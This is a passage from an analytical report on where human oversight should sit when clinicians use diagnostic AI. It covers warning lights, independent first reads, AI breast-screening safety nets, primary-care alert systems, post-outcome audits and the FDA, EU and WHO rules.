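Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the display helped only in the three cases with errors, it raised scores in those cases by about 15 points. Given the confidence interval, the true average effect could be anything from trivial to larger than most results for checklists and reflection.

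Unlike a general warning, the light gives doctors evidence about which recommendation to doubt. A doctor who becomes suspicious of all six recommendations may reject the three good ones as well. But the display showed the light together with a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A third group that saw only the reminder would have separated their effects.

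#### When all three models are wrong

The light probably performed better on planted errors than it would on ordinary ones. The researchers wrote mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, and a competent model has a good chance of spotting a mistake it wouldn't make itself. But when an AI makes a mistake on its own, other models often make the same one. One of the three raters was also GPT-5.1, which would be judging its own answer in ordinary use.

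Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85 percent, and the three models rate "heart failure" at 98, 97 and 65. The average is about 87, so the light is orange, and the doctor can't see that one model gave a much lower rating. In Ruth's case all three ratings might be high, since each model would read a file that doesn't mention her knee. Orange still means that the doctor should be vigilant, but the doctor will also see it on most sound recommendations.

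In an invented example, an AI makes 100 errors, and doctors catch 30 of them without a warning light. With the light, they catch 60 percent of the errors marked red but only 10 percent of the rest, because the absence of a red light reassures them. The light therefore does more harm than good if it marks fewer than 40 of the errors red.

| Errors marked red | Red errors caught | Other errors caught | Total caught |
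|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| 40 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

On these figures, the light must mark more than 40 percent of errors to be worth having. Even when it marks 70 percent, doctors catch only three of the 30 errors that the models share, instead of the nine they would catch at the usual rate. A hospital can't tell the size of this effect from a trial's average score, and would need the results for wrong recommendations that appeared without a red light. The registration lists a planned comparison by colour, which could supply those results.

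### Whether the benefits last

Hardly any of these measures has a track record outside experiments. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that most research on how doctors think has used experiments or simulations. People also forget their training. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies from any field that tested people at least two weeks after training to reduce bias. They found 12 adequate studies, only one of which tested whether the training carried over to different tasks.

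Checklists don't depend on memory, but they can help only if doctors use them. AHRQ points out that participants in experiments must complete the checklist for every case, while doctors in practice use checklists inconsistently. Checklists also take time and can lead to more laboratory tests and scans, drawbacks that most studies leave out.

A doctor needs neither memory nor discipline to make a light appear on the screen, but the light works only if she keeps paying attention to it. Physicians in Qazi's trial saw at most six lights, in a single session planned to last about 75 minutes. A doctor with 20 patients a day would see that many in a morning. No trial has yet tested whether doctors would still look at the lights after a month.

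## Where in the diagnostic process oversight should sit

A hospital that uses AI can place a check at five points in a diagnosis: before the AI's output appears, while staff gather information, when the doctor and the AI disagree, at sign-off, and after the outcome is known.

| Where the check sits | Errors it can catch | Extra time | What it needs to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's output appears | Wrong AI answers that the doctor would not have given | About 1.5 minutes per case in Everett's trial | A diagnosis on record before the doctor sees any AI output, summaries included |
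| While staff gather information | Unasked questions and missing tests | About 3.4 minutes per visit with a Kenyan system that also checks diagnosis and treatment | A list of required facts that doesn't depend on the working diagnosis |
| When the doctor and the AI disagree | Errors that only one of them makes | Little, if they usually agree | Two answers, each recorded before its author sees the other |
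| At sign-off | False statements that the reviewer can compare with another source | About 4.5 minutes per drafted note in simulations | Access to the patient or the original records, and authority to change the plan |
| After the outcome is known | Errors that the doctor and the AI both made | None during the visit, but months or years of waiting | An outcome that doesn't come from the AI-assisted record |

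A first read would probably have failed in Ruth Dobbs's case, because her emergency doctor also settled on heart failure. The doctor and the AI would have agreed, so nothing would have prompted a second look, and the senior physician had only their notes to read. An audit might have found the embolism, but too late to treat it. Her best chance was a check on the history while someone could still ask her about operations.

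A separate judgement by a second reader can help with a different kind of error, in which all the evidence is on the screen and one reader overlooks it. Breast screening offers the best evidence on this, because programmes screen very large numbers of women and eventually learn who had cancer.

### A safety net after the first read

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that added AI to this routine. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of them, and neither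 did for the rest.

The software includes a "safety net" for the examinations it rates most suspicious. The radiologist reads the X-rays without seeing that rating. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, the software marks the area of concern and shows an alert, which the radiologist can accept or reject.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the X-rays highly suspicious | 3,959 |
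| Alert appeared because the radiologist had found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The German radiologists accepted 48 percent of the AI's alerts. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists, who also made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, changed only about 5 percent of the answers that disagreed with it. The German alerts were rare and pointed to a specific place, and accepting one sent the case to colleagues without committing anyone to a diagnosis. An independent first read may therefore work better when clinicians can easily change their minds and the AI interrupts them only when the evidence is strong.

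After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women about equally often. The 204 cancers are 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the safety net could account for most of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have found some of them. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the extra detections will not have helped the patient.

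#### A label that appears too early

The same software also tags more than half of all examinations as "normal", and radiologists can see this tag before they open the X-rays. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. That bias could also make a radiologist overlook a cancer that the software missed. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but only follow-up can show how many they overlooked.

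The tag also complicated the study. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for the "normal" cases but switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this, and several further tests supported the adjustment, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

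They also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. This supports separate roles for AI and doctors in screening, although leaving those examinations unread would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag.

A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' and the AI's judgements fully separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that examinations above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist and the AI together found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. This design keeps the AI's help while limiting its influence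 on the first reading, but it adds work for the conference, which has to discuss every case that only the AI has flagged.

### When the AI decides how many people look

In another Swedish trial, MASAI, the AI scores each examination from 1 to 10 before any radiologist reads it. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also have the AI's help while reading. The researchers randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

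An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. False alarms occurred in 1.5 percent of both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44 percent less reading work for radiologists. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12 percent less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not clearly worse.

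When the AI underestimates a cancer, its low score removes the second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows how often this could happen, using Norwegian data and the software version from MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

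Two readers had already missed these interval cancers, and many may have left no visible sign at the time. MASAI's own interval cancers are better evidence, and they suggest that the harm from losing the second reader did not outweigh the AI's benefits. A hospital that sorted breathless patients in this way could be less confident of that, because all the women in MASAI had the same kind of X-ray, whereas Ruth's score would depend on what somebody had thought to ask her.

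### Checks during the visit

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a GPT-4o program called AI Consult to check the record while the clinician is still with the patient. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reviews the record each time the clinician finishes typing the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert requires the clinician to read and acknowledge it before continuing. Because the clinician always enters something first, the program checks a judgement the clinician has already made.

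Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that this was too late, because clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. A check at sign-off has the same problem, and the hospital may also have started treatment by then.

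The researchers randomly gave about half the clinicians access to AI Consult and compared nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Many clinicians ignored red alerts during the first month, so Penda improved the software and started coaching them. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in the AI group's records.

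| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

The largest reduction was in history-taking, where Ruth's doctors went wrong. Part of it may reflect better notes. The physicians saw only the record, so a question that a clinician asked but did not write down would have looked like an omission. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes about a fifth longer by the end of the study. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which records contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

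A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes among 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with AI and 2.0 percent without it, according to ReachMD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that AI improved clinicians' decisions but not short-term outcomes. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could miss a difference of a few patients per thousand, but better records do not prove that patients' health improved.

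#### Questions the program lets pass

AI Consult can flag a note that lacks vital signs because Penda set it to treat their absence as serious. Penda was more lenient about missing parts of the history. Early versions raised red alerts for these, and Korom and colleagues thought many of the alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the way the clinics worked too much. A hospital with the same policy might fail to catch that Ruth's surgical history is missing. It could avoid this by requiring doctors to ask a few questions for each complaint, whatever diagnosis they have in mind.

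The physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of records that ended with a green result for diagnosis, compared with 46.2 percent of those that ended with a red one. The colours were therefore informative, but a green result did not rule out a significant error, and more than half of the diagnoses left in red had none.

Penda measured how often each clinician left an alert in red and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Such a ranking encourages clinicians to read the alerts, but it also rewards agreement with the AI, because a well-founded override lowers a clinician's rank as much as a careless one. A hospital could ask clinicians for a short reason whenever they override an alert, and leave justified overrides out of the ranking.

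### Approval after the interview

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes separating the interview from the decision. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE program, which interviewed patients in Boston. It takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the case on a screen called the "clinician cockpit" and must authorise the diagnosis and plan. Google's researchers tested the system with actors playing patients.

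Under this arrangement, a physician must sign off on any advice before the patient receives it. The physician can also choose when to review the case, without a patient waiting. But the review comes after the AI has chosen all the questions, as it would with Ruth's intake program.

The AI writes a SOAP note, a standard format that gives the patient's account and the findings first, then an assessment and a plan. Software could protect the physician's judgement by hiding the assessment and plan until the physician has entered a diagnosis. A button for sending the patient a further question would let the physician ask anything the AI had not.

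The researchers mainly evaluated the quality of the final, approved consultations. A good plan can come from a good AI draft or from a careful review, so its quality alone doesn't show how many errors the physicians would catch. Planting errors in the drafts would show this, as it did in the experiment with drafted messages.

### After the outcome is known

An audit can find errors that the doctor and the AI shared, because it compares their conclusions with what happened to the patient. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening X-rays of 119 Swiss women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31 percent) and no abnormality in the other 82. A screening programme can learn from the 37 cases, but a more careful reader would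 probably not have helped the other women.

Follow-up also changes how accurate doctors and AI appear to be. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers followed women from five British screening services for 39 months. Of the cancers counted over that whole period, the first radiologist had flagged 43.7 percent and Google's AI 54.1 percent. Both would have looked much better if the study had counted only the cancers found at screening. When the researchers later ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the AI's thresholds. Routine monitoring can reveal such a change within weeks, before any outcomes are known.

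Audits also have problems with independence. Reviewers who know that a cancer followed may see signs that were not clear at the time, the same hindsight effect as in Zwaan's experiment. Including X-rays from healthy women in the audit would make this less likely. The recorded outcome may also depend on the first diagnosis. If Ruth died at home and her death certificate named heart failure, an audit would count the diagnosis as correct. A hospital would have to look for missed embolisms deliberately, for example by reviewing every patient who returns or dies within 30 days of an admission for breathlessness.

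### What the rules require

American, European and international rules all mention human judgement, but none generally requires a doctor to form a view before seeing the AI's.

#### United States

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). To be exempt, software must allow clinicians to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for this condition.

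The condition requires the software to make review possible, but it doesn't require a clinician to carry out the review or to think about the case first. Software could meet it by suggesting heart failure and listing Ruth's BNP, enlarged heart and missed tablets as its reasons. Her doctor could check each reason and find it true.

The FDA recommends that the output show missing or unexpected information. A line reading "recent surgery: not recorded" would help Ruth more than any explanation of the diagnosis, but it would appear only if the developer had listed surgery as a required input. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods.

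Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions also doesn't qualify for the exemption, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasons. Software for breathless emergency patients could therefore count as a device and face FDA oversight. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the knee operation is missing from the file, the software may rate an embolism as improbable because of the same omission that the doctor needs to notice.

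The guidance also lists patient summaries among the functions that can be exempt, although a summary can influence how a clinician sees a case. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, which is not a rule, would set stricter expectations for devices that act more independently or affect more serious decisions, according to the law firm Katten (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

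#### European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since courses on bias have made doctors more aware of it without clearly reducing their errors. The same article sets a stricter rule for AI that remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar requirement for diagnosis.

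Article 14 also does not apply to medical devices yet. According to Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. This could change again before then, as Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a pending European Commission proposal to make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for such devices.

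#### World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued non-binding guidance on large AI models in health care. The guidance warns of automation bias, according to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* lists "meaningful oversight" by professionals among its principles, but that principle does not specify when the oversight should happen.

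WHO is more specific about what should happen after release. It recommends that governments require independent third parties to audit large-scale systems and publish the results, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Such audits, independent of both the developer and the doctor, could reveal that a system regularly misses embolisms after surgery, but they would not give a doctor an independent view of a particular patient.

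A hospital could satisfy most of these provisions by having a trained physician sign a well-explained AI diagnosis. The BMJ critique of the clinician in the loop applies here because this arrangement relies on physicians to find errors at the stage where they have the least independent information.

### Objections to earlier checks

One objection to earlier checks is that they take time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for Penda's clinicians with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for those without it. A difference of that size would add more than an hour to a day with 20 patients. Longer visits also keep other patients waiting, which is dangerous in an emergency department.

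The time added depends on how many cases receive the extra check. In PRAIM, radiologists took a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the software rated highly suspicious, but these made up only 1.5 percent of the total. Even if the safety net caused all the extra time on these examinations, it would add only a second or two per woman screened. A hospital could likewise require an independent first read only for complaints that could have a dangerous cause, such as sudden breathlessness.

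Another objection is that withholding a good AI does harm. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored at least as well as those who judged first. In Penda's study, AI Consult ran silently for clinicians without access and stored its alerts. One of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died after the program had recorded several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been prevented if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts.

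That case is a strong argument against withholding an AI's warnings for a whole visit, but an independent first read requires only a short delay. The safety net in PRAIM and the alerts in AI Consult both appear as soon as the clinician has recorded a judgement, while there is still time to change it. When a patient may be in immediate danger, the software can skip that delay. A hospital could also let an AI suggest questions from the start and withhold only its diagnosis, so that it still helps with the history but is less likely to anchor the clinician.

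Doctors often can't make a first diagnosis that is fully independent of AI. Patients arrive with a chatbot's explanation, and referral letters contain diagnoses that may have come from an AI. Doctors in a hurry can also type "breathlessness" into the box for a first diagnosis just to make the AI's answer appear. No software setting can prevent all of this, but a hospital can learn whether its reviews work without getting a perfect first diagnosis from every doctor. It could ask for a careful first diagnosis in 100 randomly chosen visits a month. At about 90 seconds each, this would take about two and a half hours a month. The hospital could then count how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's, which it can't do from signed notes alone.
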